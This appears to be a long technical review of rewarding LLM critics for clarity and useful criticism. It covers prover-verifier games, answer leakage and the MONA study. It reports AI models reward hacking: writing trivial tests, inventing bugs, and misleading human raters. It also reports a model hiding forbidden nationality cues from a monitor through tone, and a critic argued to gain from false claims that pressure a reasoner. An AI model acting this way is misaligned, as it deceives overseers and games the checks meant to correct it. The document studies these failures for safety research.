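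Wang and colleagues found the opposite. When they rewarded reasons even after a wrong choice, average accuracy fell from 63.4% to 62.8%, and the reward stagnated or declined late in training. The two results are consistent if the effect depends on how reliably the reasons can be checked when the verdict is wrong. In their data, a wrong choice almost always came with a flawed critique, so any bonus the scoring model gave in those cases was probably a mistake. By contrast, the formula correctly scores a box drawn on an image known to be faulty, whatever verdict the verifier would have given on the image.

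## Rewarding clarity without rewarding style

A critic can reach the right verdict for sound reasons and still write a critique that its reader cannot use. Clarity here means how easily a given reader can find a critique's claims, check them and act on them. The definition has to specify a reader because a small language model may be unable to use a remark that a mathematician understands immediately.

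The table applies the definition to four critiques of the baker's wrong answer of 15:

| Critique (invented) | True? | Can the reader find, check and act on the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect: take away the 8 broken eggs before dividing | Yes | Yes |
| Incorrect: each cake takes 5 eggs, so divide 60 by 5 | No | Yes |
| Incorrect: the dividend is gross where net of attrition obtains | Yes | Hardly |
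| This is a thoughtful and well-organised solution, although the quantities undoubtedly deserve more careful attention | Too vague to say | No |

The claim about 5 eggs per cake is clear but false. A reader can check the problem, see that a cake takes 4 eggs, and reject the claim. The remark about gross and net is true but so garbled that most readers could not confirm or use it. Clarity is therefore no evidence of truth, though it makes a false claim easier to catch. The polite remark in the last row is fluent, confident and the longest of the four, but it contains nothing to check.

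Clarity is easiest to confuse with persuasiveness. A persuasive text makes the reader more likely to accept its claims, true or false. A clear text makes the reader more likely to accept the true ones and reject the false ones. Let $a_T$ be the share of true claims that the reader accepts and $a_F$ the share of false ones. Persuasiveness is then the average of the two, and the part of clarity that concerns checking is the difference $a_T-a_F$. With invented acceptance rates:

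| Style of writing | Accepts true claims | Accepts false claims | Average | Difference | Right judgements, if half the claims are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 40% | 55% | 30 points | 65% |
| More persuasive | 90% | 70% | 80% | 20 points | 60% |
| Clearer | 85% | 20% | 52.5% | 65 points | 82.5% |

The refinement reward already partly rewards clarity, since a reasoner that can't act on a critique will rarely revise correctly because of it. A separate clarity reward adds to this only if it uses a different reader, such as a person or a weaker model, or measures something the revision doesn't show.

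### Asking a judge

The easiest way to measure a critique's clarity is to have a person or a judge model rate it, say from 0 to 1. This needs neither an oracle nor a revision, but it measures how clear the critique seems to someone who doesn't have to use it.

RCO's human study suggests how much such impressions can differ from usefulness. Yu and colleagues compared RCO's critic with the critic trained on direct preferences and two others. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a small open model, wrote all the revisions. In the table, RCO's lead is the share of cases in which people preferred its side minus the share in which they preferred the other.

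| Critic compared with RCO's | RCO's lead on critiques | RCO's lead on revisions |
|---|---|---|
| The same model before training | 31.0 points | 22.5 points |
| The same model trained on direct preferences between critiques | 8.5 points | 20.5 points |
| LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct | 50.5 points | 19.5 points |

People liked the three rival critics' texts to very different degrees, but the revisions that followed were about equally good. On question answering, people preferred the critiques from the critic trained on direct preferences to RCO's by 7.5 points, but preferred the revisions based on RCO's critiques by 10 points. Each task had only 40 answers, so any single result could be due to chance. Across all 15 combinations of task and rival, the correlation between RCO's lead in critique preference and its lead in revision preference is about 0.39 (calculated).

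The evaluators also picked one main reason for each preference: accuracy, thoroughness, clarity or constructive suggestions. Yu and colleagues conclude that RCO's critiques were accurate and clear and gave steps the reasoner could easily follow. The critic trained on direct preferences often wrote richer, more thorough analyses, but its suggestions tended to be vague, and it sometimes misidentified what it was supposed to criticise. That critic had learned from a judge model's choices between critiques, and such training can teach these habits.

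Part of the gap may arise because people judged how the critiques read, while a 7-billion-parameter model had to act on them. A long analysis that a person finds insightful could confuse a model of that size, so both measures could be accurate.

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, an OpenAI model trained to criticise code using people's preferences between critiques. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that were trivial or didn't exist, and settings that caught more real bugs also produced more of these bad reports. A rater impressed by the number of problems listed would reward real and bad reports alike. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) reports that training on human preferences made models better at convincing people with limited time but no better at the tasks. People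 accepted more of the wrong answers, which is a rise in $a_F$.

In a more recent case, from 2026, Wang and colleagues' critic padded its critiques even though their scoring model compared content and didn't rate style.

### Asking a reader to check the text

A reader's success at checking is harder to fake, because the reader's judgements can be marked right or wrong. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used this measure to assess how easily solutions to school arithmetic problems can be checked, a property they call legibility. A large prover model from the GPT-4 family writes solutions, and a much smaller verifier model scores how likely each one is to be correct.

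The prover was first trained on correctness alone. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer, worked through each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds per solution judged these solutions less accurately and more slowly than those from before training. Clarity can therefore decline under a reward that ignores style, because nothing in the reward favors clear solutions.

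Their remedy is a game that aims at two conditions. Let $R(z)$ be the oracle's result for a solution $z$ and $V(z)$ the verifier's score, here between 0 and 1:

- **Completeness:** the helpful prover's solutions have $R(z)=1$ and $V(z)=1$.
- **Soundness:** any solution with $R(z)=0$, from any prover of the same model family, has $V(z)=0$.

In the notation above, this is a reader with $a_T=1$ and $a_F=0$. Real models only approximate it. Training alternates between two stages over several rounds:

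1. A fresh verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using a balanced mix of solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The prover trains by reinforcement learning in two roles, which its prompt assigns at random. In the helpful role it earns the most for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role for incorrect ones that do.

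Including a sneaky prover makes the game measure more than persuasion. If a confident tone could persuade the verifier, the sneaky prover would adopt it, and the next verifier would learn to ignore it.

Over the rounds, the sneaky prover needed more and more training to fool the verifier. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions more accurately and faster. By the end, its solutions were as easy to judge as those from before training, and far more of them were correct. It remained less accurate than the prover trained on correctness alone, and Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a legibility tax. They suggest that the loss might be avoided if one model reasoned without any demand for clarity and a second turned the reasoning into a readable proof. A critic could work in the same two steps.

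The main human study is fairly strong evidence. Seventy-five people gave about 16,000 judgements, and each saw a balanced mix of correct and incorrect solutions, so a prover couldn't raise their accuracy just by being convincing. But the problems were easy, came from one dataset and had known answers. The finding that sneaky solutions also became harder for people to catch comes from a pilot that Kirchner and colleagues consider potentially flawed, in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month.

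The results depended on the verifier's size. Training went similarly with verifiers that had used between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the solutions degenerated. With a verifier as large as the prover, the prover solved the problems well but wrote solutions that were hard to follow. A critic's reader probably needs to be in a similar size range, since a very capable reader can understand a garbled critique and a very weak one can't check even a clear one.

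Kirchner and colleagues also ran a version in which the prover had no assigned role and was rewarded only with the verifier's score, not for correctness. They trained each round until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. Retraining the verifier generally delayed this collapse, and with some larger verifiers, accuracy eventually stayed above that threshold for a whole training run. But the pilot study found no significant improvement in how well people judged the solutions. A critic rewarded only for a clarity score would have the same incentive to exploit the score, and there would be no sneaky rival to expose the problem.

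### Asking how probable the solution becomes

Training can base the reward on a reader model's probabilities instead of waiting for its judgement. Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) of Sakana AI trained a teacher model this way in *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*. The teacher reads a question and its solution, then writes an explanation that connects them. A student model reads the question and the explanation, and the teacher gets a higher reward if the student assigns the solution a higher probability.

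Let $p_k$ be the student's probability for the $k$-th token of the solution after reading the explanation. The first part of the reward is

$$r_{\text{sol}}=\operatorname{avg}_k\,\log p_k+\alpha\,\min_k\,\log p_k$$

The second part checks the explanation itself. At each of its tokens $j$, $D_j$ measures how far the teacher's distribution over the next token (with the solution in view) differs from the student's (with only the question and the explanation so far). The full reward subtracts these differences:

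$$r=r_{\text{sol}}-\lambda\big(\operatorname{avg}_j D_j+\alpha\,\max_j D_j\big),\qquad \lambda=3,\;\alpha=0.01$$

For a critic, the reference answer would replace the solution and the reasoner would be the student. The measure would then give a graded signal even when sampled revisions give none. Suppose a critique raises the chance of the correct answer from 0.1% to 1%. Nearly every revision would still fail, but the natural logarithm of the probability would rise by 2.3 (calculated). The measure also takes only one pass over the known answer, so the reasoner doesn't have to generate anything. However, it scores only that wording of the answer, so making other correct answers more likely would not raise the score.

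Cetin and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter teacher, used its explanations to train new students, and tested the students on competition mathematics and science questions. They compared these students with others trained on edited reasoning from DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, for the same training questions.

| What the 7-billion-parameter student learned from | Average over three tests |
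|---|---|
| Nothing further | 39.2% |
| Edited reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 | 46.6% |
| Teacher with the full reward | 49.5% |
| Teacher without the minimum and maximum terms | 47.4% |
| Teacher rewarded only for the solution's probability | 34.1% |

The lead over DeepSeek-R1's reasoning is small, at one of 30 problems on one test, four of 500 on another and nine of 198 on the third (calculated). The explanations that were clear to a small model also helped a 32-billion-parameter student, which reached 73.2% compared with 71.5%.

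Cetin and colleagues tested the measure more directly in another experiment. Before the reinforcement learning stage, they had the teacher write 16 explanations for every question and ranked them by reward. They trained 16 students, one on all the top-ranked explanations, one on all the second-ranked, and so on. The correlation between rank and the students' results was above 0.89. Each student learned from thousands of explanations, which averages out errors in the ranking, so the reward could still be unreliable for a single explanation.

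The last row of the table shows the result of training without the second part of the reward. The teacher learned to repeat the solution instead of explaining it, which made the solution very probable but taught the students nothing. They ended up worse than a model with no further training. The probability of the solution after a student reads the explanation is therefore not a measure of clarity by itself.

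The penalty that prevented this would have a drawback for critics, because it lowers the reward for any text the student wouldn't have expected. That makes sense for a student who must later produce such reasoning alone, but the most useful thing a critic can mention may be what the reasoner overlooked. If a reasoner overlooked the broken eggs, it would assign a low probability to a sentence about them, so the penalty would discourage the critic from mentioning them. This is hypothetical, since Cetin and colleagues trained teachers, not critics.

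Averages can also reward padding. Suppose an explanation of 50 tokens has one difficult token with $D_j=5$, and the other 49 are predictable to the student, with $D_j=0$. The average is 0.1, which lowers the reward by 0.3. Adding another 50 predictable tokens would halve that penalty to 0.15 without making the difficult step any easier (calculated). When Cetin and colleagues removed the minimum and maximum terms, the explanations became almost twice as long as DeepSeek-R1's edited reasoning and filled up with repetition. With the full reward, they were 39% longer than that reasoning. Padding still gains 0.15 under the full reward, but the maximum term adds a penalty for the difficult step that padding can't dilute, and any extra token could raise that penalty.

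### A small weight can have a large effect

Whatever the measure, a designer who wants clarity to count a little will probably add it to the refinement reward with a small weight $w$. If critique $i$ leads to the revised answer $y'_i$ and has the clarity score $k_i$, its reward is

$$r_i=R(y'_i)+w\,k_i$$

With $w=0.1$, clarity seems unable to compete with correctness, since even a perfect score adds only 0.1. That holds only in groups where some revisions succeed and others fail. If every revision fails, $R(y'_i)$ is 0 throughout, and the group-relative advantage becomes

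$$A_i=\frac{w\,k_i-w\,\bar k}{w\,\sigma_k}=\frac{k_i-\bar k}{\sigma_k}$$

where $\bar k$ is the group's mean clarity and $\sigma_k$ its standard deviation. The weight cancels. The table compares such a group with one in which only the least clear critique led to a correct revision (calculated):

| Clarity score | All fail, $w=0.1$ | All fail, $w=1$ | Least clear succeeds, $w=0.1$ | Least clear succeeds, $w=1$ |
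|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | −1.34 | −1.34 | +1.73 | +1.70 |
| 0.7 | −0.45 | −0.45 | −0.60 | −0.85 |
| 0.8 | +0.45 | +0.45 | −0.58 | −0.57 |
| 0.9 | +1.34 | +1.34 | −0.55 | −0.28 |

With the small weight, the three failures in the mixed group get nearly the same advantage, as intended. In the group of failures, clarity alone determines the advantages at either weight. The size of the clarity differences doesn't matter either, because scores of 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 and 0.83 would give the same four advantages, even if the judge's ratings vary by more than those differences from one reading to the next.

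Groups in which every attempt fails are common early in training, making up about two thirds of groups of eight at a 5% success rate. Dividing by the standard deviation makes the average squared advantage 1 in every group whose rewards differ, so by that measure about two thirds of the critic's training signal would depend on clarity alone. In those groups, the critic would learn to give wrong or useless advice more clearly. VeriGate also adds a signal only when every attempt fails, but its signal estimates whether the steps are sound, which a clarity score doesn't.

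One fix is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. With $w=0.1$, the advantages in the group of failures then range from −0.015 to +0.015, compared with about +0.74 for the successful critique in the mixed group. Another fix is to divide by the standard deviation of the correctness rewards alone and drop the clarity term when that standard deviation is zero.

Cetin and colleagues chose their $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ so that the parts of the reward would be roughly the same size on the teacher's first outputs. They use the same group-relative advantages, so size is only a rough guide to a part's influence. A large part that is nearly constant within a group has almost no influence, so a small part that varies a lot can dominate. They report that small changes to $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ hardly affected how the reward ranked explanations.

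### Multiplying clarity by correctness

Multiplication is the other obvious fix:

$$r_i=R(y'_i)\,k_i$$

If every revision fails, every reward is now 0. The group no longer reinforces style, but it provides no other training signal either, which brings back the problem of sparse rewards.

The same effect can still occur in groups where every revision succeeds. Four successful critiques with clarity scores from 0.6 to 0.9 again get advantages from −1.34 to +1.34. That is reasonable if all four are sound, but the group may include false alarms that the reasoner ignored, and a clearly written false alarm could get the highest advantage. To prevent this, the product also needs a factor for the verdict's correctness, and ideally one for the quality of the reasons, like the meta-verifier's score in DeepSeekMath-V2.

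Multiplying the reward for a correct revision by a clarity score can also penalize a critique that worked. Suppose three of four critiques lead to correct revisions and have clarity scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. The critique that scored 0.2 gets an advantage of −0.74 (calculated). A designer may want this penalty for the sake of human readers, but not if final accuracy is the only goal.

Kirchner and colleagues tested a related form of gating. Let $\tilde V$ be the verifier's score minus the average score of solutions to the same problem in the same role. For the helpful prover, the reward they used in their main results is

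$$r=\begin{cases}\tilde V&\text{if }\tilde V>0\text{ and the solution is correct}\\-\tilde V&\text{if }\tilde V>0\text{ and the solution is incorrect}\\-1&\text{if }\tilde V\le 0\end{cases}$$

The gated reward is simply the verifier's score for a correct solution and −2 for an incorrect one. The next table compares them, using invented scores with an average of 0:

| Helpful prover's solution | Verifier's score | Main reward | Gated reward |
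|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and convincing | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Incorrect but convincing | +0.5 | −0.5 | −2 |
| Correct but unconvincing | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Incorrect and unconvincing | −0.5 | −1 | −2 |

The gated reward never ranks a convincing mistake above a correct solution that fails to convince, as the main reward does. But training went worse with the gated reward, and the number of steps the sneaky prover needed to fool the verifier didn't rise consistently from round to round.

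Kirchner and colleagues think style was the cause. Under the gated reward, the two roles quickly settled into different ways of writing, and a very small classifier could tell their solutions apart throughout training. Since most helpful solutions were correct and most sneaky ones incorrect, the verifier could score well by recognising the style without checking the arithmetic. Under the main reward, the same kind of classifier did no better than chance by the last round. The researchers also say they may not have found the best settings for the gated reward.

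This result depends on two opposed roles and a verifier that trains on their outputs. A critic scored by a fixed judge has neither, so the result is not a general argument against gating. But the same risk could arise if sound critiques share a style and the judge keeps learning from the critic's own critiques, as MetaRM did in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

### Filtering critiques instead of scoring them

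A designer can also use the product as a yes-or-no test, as Jin and colleagues do with their two checks on a weak model's critiques. They keep a critique $c$ of an answer $y$ only if

$$h=r_{\text{out}}(x,y')\cdot r_{\text{rub}}(x,y,c)=1$$

The outcome check $r_{\text{out}}$ is 1 if the revised answer is correct, and the rubric check $r_{\text{rub}}$ is 1 if the critique is useful as guidance. The rubric check is pass or fail, so once a critique passes, more polish doesn't raise its reward. Rewards also aren't divided by the group's spread, which could enlarge small differences. As with multiplication, the drawback is that a question on which every revision fails contributes no critiques.

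The strong reasoner learns from the critiques that pass, but the weak critic doesn't. Training moves the token probabilities the reasoner produces without a critique closer to those it produces with one. The aim is for the reasoner to no longer need the critique.

On IFEval, which tests instruction following, Phi-4-14B's average accuracy rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%, where it finished. On 121 science questions, Qwen3-4B rose from 38.2% to 42.7% in its best epoch but finished at 39.3%. Jin and colleagues selected the peaks using the same questions on which they report results, which makes the science result in particular look better than it is.

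Jin and colleagues didn't test either check on its own, so we can't tell from their results how much the rubric check contributed. They want to supervise models on work that nobody can reliably label, but the outcome check, $r_{\text{out}}$, requires knowing whether the revised answer is correct, which limits where the method applies. Without the outcome check, only the rubric check would remain, and a critique could pass by sounding useful.

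## Leaked answers, private conventions and manipulation of the reasoner

A critique can earn the refinement reward without criticising anything. Suppose the critic solves the baker's problem itself and writes "Incorrect: the answer is 13". The reasoner copies the number, so the critique earns the full refinement reward, and it would earn the full verdict reward too. Researchers call this answer leakage. The first premise holds because the critique caused the correct revision, but the second fails because the critique never mentions the broken eggs.

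### Critiques that contain the answer

Leakage does little harm if only the final answer matters and the critic is good at solving the problems. The critic then serves as a second solver instead of a critic. But if the reasoner copies every answer it receives, final accuracy equals the critic's accuracy, so a critic that solves 60% of the problems would lower a reasoner's accuracy from 80% to 60%.

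In many experiments the critic and the reasoner start from the same model, so an answer leaked by the critic amounts to one more attempt at the problem. Xi and colleagues report that rounds of answer, critique and revision use computing power more efficiently than generating three times as many separate answers, which suggests that their critic contributes more than an extra attempt would. But their reasoner was trained only by imitation, while the critic was also trained with reinforcement learning. This may have made the critic the better solver, so leaked answers could still explain part of the gain.

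Leakage defeats the purpose of using a critic that is weaker than the reasoner. Such a critic can't solve the problems the reasoner most needs help with, but it might still spot a fault in a solution. If the training problems are easy enough for the critic to solve, the refinement reward may teach it to solve them instead of looking for faults, which is useless on harder problems. Leaked answers also don't help people who need to learn what was wrong with a solution, since they would have to take the answer on trust.

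A diagnosis can also leak part or all of the answer. On a yes-or-no question, the verdict "incorrect" gives the answer away. In one example from CTRL, the reasoner's program stores its data in a min-heap, a structure that gives quick access to the smallest item. The critic points out that the program reads the heap incorrectly and handles queries inefficiently, and suggests specific changes. The revised program uses a max-heap and is correct. Such specific suggestions supply part of the solution, but they also identify what was wrong.

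### Filters and tests for leakage

*RefCritic* tries to prevent leaks from the start of training. A stronger model writes the first critiques, and rules filter out those that have wrong verdicts, don't follow the instructions or risk revealing the solution. The critic then learns to imitate the roughly 10,000 that remain. Its prompt includes an instruction not to solve the problem and ends with "Do not expose any answer!" The reasoner sees only the critic's suggestions, not the long reasoning before them, so the critic can work out the answer in that reasoning without leaking it.

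However, the reinforcement learning that follows doesn't penalize leaks. If leaking critiques led to more correct revisions, the refinement reward would have made them more common again, regardless of how many the filter had removed. *RefCritic* doesn't report how often its trained critic leaked answers, and published leakage rates for critics trained by reinforcement learning are hard to find.

A restricted format leaves less room for leaks. *REFINER* (Paul, Ismayilzada and colleagues, 2023) describes an early critic whose comments on arithmetic problems follow templates, such as "An operator is missing". That comment would fit the baker's mistake without giving the answer. But templates cover only the errors their designers foresaw. For another task, choosing moral actions in short stories, the researchers deliberately leak part of the reference answer by including phrases from it in the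 critic's comments.

A designer could also subtract a penalty whenever the reference answer appears in the critique. But a rule that searches for "13" would miss "52 divided by 4" and "a baker's dozen", and training could make such indirect wordings more common.

Masking measures leakage after training. The tester replaces the answer with a blank wherever it appears in the critique and asks the reasoner to revise again. The rates below are invented, for a reasoner that succeeds 40% of the time without a critique:

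| Critique | Correct revisions, critique as written | Correct revisions, answer masked |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect: the answer is 13 | 95% | 40% |
| Incorrect: take away the 8 broken eggs first, which gives 13 | 97% | 70% |
| Incorrect: take away the 8 broken eggs first | 70% | 70% |

The refinement reward would score the bare answer above the sound diagnosis, while the masked results correctly rank the diagnosis higher. However, masking misses disguised answers, and the blank may confuse the reasoner. Masking is also hard to apply to a program or a proof, which has no single answer to hide.

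Another test is to change the question. If the baker buys 6 boxes instead of 5, the right answer becomes 16. "Take away the 8 broken eggs first" is still good advice, but "the answer is 13" is now wrong. This test also catches disguised answers, though someone has to write a variant in which the same mistake is possible.

### Critiques that work on one reasoner

The third premise is that a critique that helps this reasoner is a good critique in general. But the reward measures how one model responds, and that model may have quirks. Suppose a reasoner checks its work unusually well after reading "Let us proceed systematically", and then succeeds 75% of the time. The phrase would receive a higher reward than the diagnosis in the table, although it might not help another model. If training reinforces the phrase, it becomes a private convention between the critic and the reasoner.

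It is useful for a critic to adapt to its reasoner to some extent, since a small model needs simpler advice than a large one. But the critic's results may then depend on how the reasoner was trained beforehand. Xi and colleagues trained their reasoner on 12,000 example revisions before they trained the critic, so the critic never had to work with a reasoner that was bad at using critiques.

The obvious test is to give the critiques to a different reasoner. Xie and colleagues trained CTRL's critic with Qwen2.5-Coder as the reasoner and then paired it with GPT-4o, a stronger model from another company. The table shows how much training improved the critic, measured as the reasoner's accuracy with the trained critic minus its accuracy with the untrained one (calculated, in points):

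| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Coder revises | GPT-4o revises |
|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | +3.4 | +2.8 |
| LiveCodeBench | +1.1 | −2.0 |
| MBPP+ | +1.0 | +1.2 |

On CodeContests, most of the benefit carried over to GPT-4o, so it can't have come mainly from phrases that affect only Qwen2.5-Coder. About half of the 2.8-point gain came from breaking fewer correct programs and half from repairing more wrong ones. On LiveCodeBench, the untrained critic raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.3% to 35.4%, while the trained critic raised it only to 33.4%. These percentages fit 112 problems with five runs each, which would make the difference between the critics 11 programs out of 560. The difference could be due to chance, or some of what the trained critic learned may suit only its original reasoner.

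The transfer test in MarsRL is weaker evidence about critiques. When Liu and colleagues swapped the solver, accuracy on BeyondAIME rose from 70.6% to 73.3% for Qwen3-235B and from 71.3% to 74.1% for DeepSeek V3.1. But they kept the same corrector, which reads the verifier's reports. The verifier and corrector share one set of weights and trained together, so swapping the solver would not reveal a convention between them.

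The corrector might also replace the solver's answers with its own. On AIME 2025, DeepSeek V3.1 with the trained verifier and corrector scored 91.2%, almost the same as the trained model solving the problems alone (91.1%). Replacement alone doesn't explain the result on BeyondAIME, where the combination scored 74.1%, higher than both DeepSeek V3.1 alone and the trained model alone (70.2%).

*RefCritic* also tests its critic on stronger models, but there it uses only the verdicts. Using them to filter the answers of QwQ, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, before a vote raised accuracy on AIME 2025 by 1.5 points. Verdicts also transferred better than advice to a new subject. On GPQA's science questions, filtering with the critic built on R1-Distill-14B raised that model's voting accuracy from 61.6% to 65.1%, while revising answers on the critic's advice raised its single-answer accuracy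 only from 58.7% to 59.3%.

Paul and colleagues provide a cleaner case because their critic could not adapt to any reasoner's reactions during training. It learned from solutions into which the researchers had inserted known errors. The critic has only 220 million parameters, yet its comments raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on a set of arithmetic word problems from 67.1% to 70.6%. When GPT-3.5 criticised its own work, its accuracy reached only 67.6%. Naming the fault can therefore help a reasoner the critic never trained with, at least on simple problems with a few known types of error.

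Paul and colleagues also found cases in which the critic correctly identified the error but the reasoner still gave a wrong equation. Such critiques would have received no refinement reward, so this reward can undervalue sound criticism as well as overvalue critiques that leak the answer.

Changing the reasoner and masking the answer detect different problems:

| What makes the critique work | With another reasoner | With the answer masked |
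|---|---|---|
| It names the fault | Still works | Still works |
| It states the answer | Still works | Stops working |
| It uses a phrase that affects only this reasoner | Stops working | Still works |
| It uses pressure that affects most reasoners | Still works | Still works |

CTRL's results with GPT-4o could therefore be due to leaked answers, since any capable model can copy a solution from a critique. A critique that works by pressuring the reasoner passes both tests, so someone has to check whether its claims are true.

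### When the reasoner learns too

If the reasoner trains alongside the critic, it can learn how far to trust the critiques. Paul and colleagues tested this by training a reasoner with a perfect critic but replacing a share of the critic's comments with random ones. When more than 75% were random, the reasoner learned to ignore the critic. At test time it did no better with perfect comments than with those of an ordinary trained critic. When less than half were random, the random comments did no measurable harm.

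A reasoner can also trust comments too much. One trained only with perfect comments did badly when some comments at test time were random. When 25% were random, it already did worse than with the ordinary trained critic, and when more than 50% were random, the comments significantly harmed its performance.

Paul and colleagues trained only the reasoner, by supervised learning, and kept the critic fixed. In joint reinforcement learning, the same effect could stop the critic from learning at all. If early critiques are poor, the reasoner learns to ignore them. Differences in reward between critiques are then pure noise, so the critic has no signal for improving its critiques and the reasoner continues to ignore them. Training the critic first, by imitation or with a fixed reasoner, should lower this risk.

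Two models that learn together can also develop a private convention. Kirchner and colleagues saw something close to this under their gated reward, when the verifier could recognise the two provers by their styles. A critic and a reasoner could similarly come to use a certain opening sentence to mean "change your answer". Final accuracy would be unaffected, but a person reading the critique would miss the signal.

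Training the reasoner with many kinds of critique makes such habits less useful. *ReCrit* trains its reasoner with feedback that is randomly opposing, neutral or supportive. The feedback's attitude is therefore unrelated to whether the answer is correct, and the reasoner has to judge that for itself. A critic would then gain less from an insistent tone.

### The argument that later rewards train manipulation

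A critic manipulates the reasoner if it changes the answer by pressure or deception instead of a true account of the fault. The argument that the refinement reward can train this has three premises:

1. Training strengthens whatever in a critique raises the later reward, whether or not it is honest.
2. Pressure or deception can raise that reward above what an honest critique of the same answer would earn.
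3. The critic sometimes writes such critiques, so training has examples to reinforce.

The first premise follows from the policy gradient, which uses the outcome only as a number. The third premise is plausible because existing critics, such as CriticGPT and the one trained with CTRL, already make false claims.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Reasoners often fail to repair a wrong answer after a correct objection, as in Tanveer's experiment. Suppose the critique "Take away the 8 broken eggs first" leads the reasoner to the right answer 70% of the time, and adding the false claim "two other checkers found the same error" raises this to 85%. The false claim increases the average reward by 0.15, so training would reinforce it.

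Pressure is riskier for the critic, because it also makes the reasoner abandon correct answers. The earlier condition for when a challenge raises the reward still applies, but with the changes in the repair and break rates instead of the rates themselves. If forceful wording adds 10 points to the repair rate and 30 to the break rate, it raises the reward only if fewer than a quarter of the rejected answers are correct. This is consistent with Tianzhu Zhang's finding that forceful instructions to revise lowered accuracy, since those instructions were given whether or not the answer was wrong. Pressure also increases the reward more when the critic's verdicts are better, because fewer of the answers it rejects are correct ones that the reasoner might abandon.

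None of this shows that a trained critic has manipulated a reasoner. A related experiment on agents provides the best evidence that rewards from later steps can teach a model to covertly influence another step.

### MONA: approval instead of later rewards

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, study what they call multi-step reward hacking, in which a model earns an undeserved reward through at least two steps that don't earn it separately. Ordinary reinforcement learning allows this because it credits each step with the rewards that follow:

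$$r_i+\sum_{j>i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r_j$$

Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval, drops the later rewards and adds an overseer's judgement:

$$r_i^{I}+r_i^{A}$$

Here $r_i^{I}$ is the immediate reward for the step, and $r_i^{A}$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later. The overseer makes this estimate without observing what the step leads to. The model can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to work.

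Farquhar and colleagues compare the two methods on three tasks. Both use the same rewards for each step and differ only in whether rewards from later steps count towards earlier ones.

In the first task, Gemini 1.5 Flash writes tests for a programming problem and then a program. A judge model scores the tests for being valid and correct, and the tests score the program. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but too simple, such as tests with the same output in every case. Its programs then passed easily but did badly on better tests that the researchers held back. With MONA, the model earned less reward in training but wrote programs that did better on the held-back tests.

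The second task is closer to a critic with a leakage filter. The model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepts or rejects the loan from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalises any mention of nationality. By design, nationality always predicts the right decision in the data, while the sign of the applicant's cash flow predicts it only 70% of the time. The model therefore gets more reward if it can convey the nationality in the rewritten text without the monitor detecting it.

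With ordinary training, the model learned to convey the applicant's nationality through the rewritten text. Its decisions were better than they could have been without the nationality, yet the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. In one example, the text described a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally but an English applicant's identical finances in a more doubtful tone. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the model's score fell sharply. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference, and the model scored about as well as it could without that information.

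The experiment shows that forbidden information can get past a filter, but it does not show that the filter causes the model to disguise that information. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so that it favoured mentions of nationality, and the model still used the hidden signal. They think the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before training.

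This task also provides evidence of collusion between roles that train together, since the same model wrote the text and made the decision. Using a frozen copy of the model as the decision-maker, Farquhar and colleagues found that the model first learned a signal that needed little coordination. Later in training, it learned a better signal that depended on the two steps learning together.

The third task is a small grid world in which an agent should push one block into a hole, after which a camera ends the episode. The agent can get more reward by blocking the camera with one block and then pushing both into the hole. An agent trained with MONA pushed in one block as intended, while agents that planned further ahead learned to block the camera.

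MONA sacrifices some performance because the model won't learn a good strategy if the overseer can't see why it is good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, that baffled experts but turned out to be brilliant. In the grid world, agents with noisier approval also had to plan further ahead to do the task well. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for current systems, where they think developers can still detect and correct most reward hacking.

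For a critic, MONA would mean rewarding the critique before anyone sees the revision. The verdict reward and the meta-verifier in DeepSeekMath-V2 already work this way. So does training critics on a judge's direct preferences between critiques, since the judge never sees the revisions. Critics trained like this did worse than RCO's in the comparison by Yu and colleagues, so ignoring the outcome can produce worse critics, though a more careful overseer might reduce the loss.

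A critic rewarded for the overseer's approval no longer gains by influencing the reasoner's later answer, but it does gain by impressing the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't prevent reward hacking within a single step, so a persuasive but false critique could still earn approval.

### A fixed reasoner and a reliable oracle

Even without MONA, the usual critic setup has some protection against these problems. A fixed reasoner can't learn a private convention, and a reliable oracle gives no reward for wrong answers. So the critic gains nothing by misleading the reasoner about the answer, and naming the real fault is often the most reliable way to get a correct revision. CTRL comes close to these conditions because it uses a fixed reasoner and unit tests.

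But fixing the reasoner isn't enough, because a model that never learns can still react in ways that a writer can learn to exploit. In another version of the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues kept MONA's short planning horizon but based the approval on what a frozen model decided after reading the rewritten text. The writing model quickly learned to signal nationality through the text's tone, and the frozen model's decisions changed accordingly. This setup closely matches the refinement reward, with the rewritten text corresponding to the critique and the frozen model to the reasoner.

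This experiment doesn't count against the requirement of a reliable oracle. The loan reward favoured decisions based on nationality, which the designers had forbidden, so it didn't measure what they wanted. If the reward had measured that, the hidden signal would have earned nothing. The reply therefore depends mostly on the oracle, and it is weaker where the oracle is less reliable, as with incomplete tests or a judge model.

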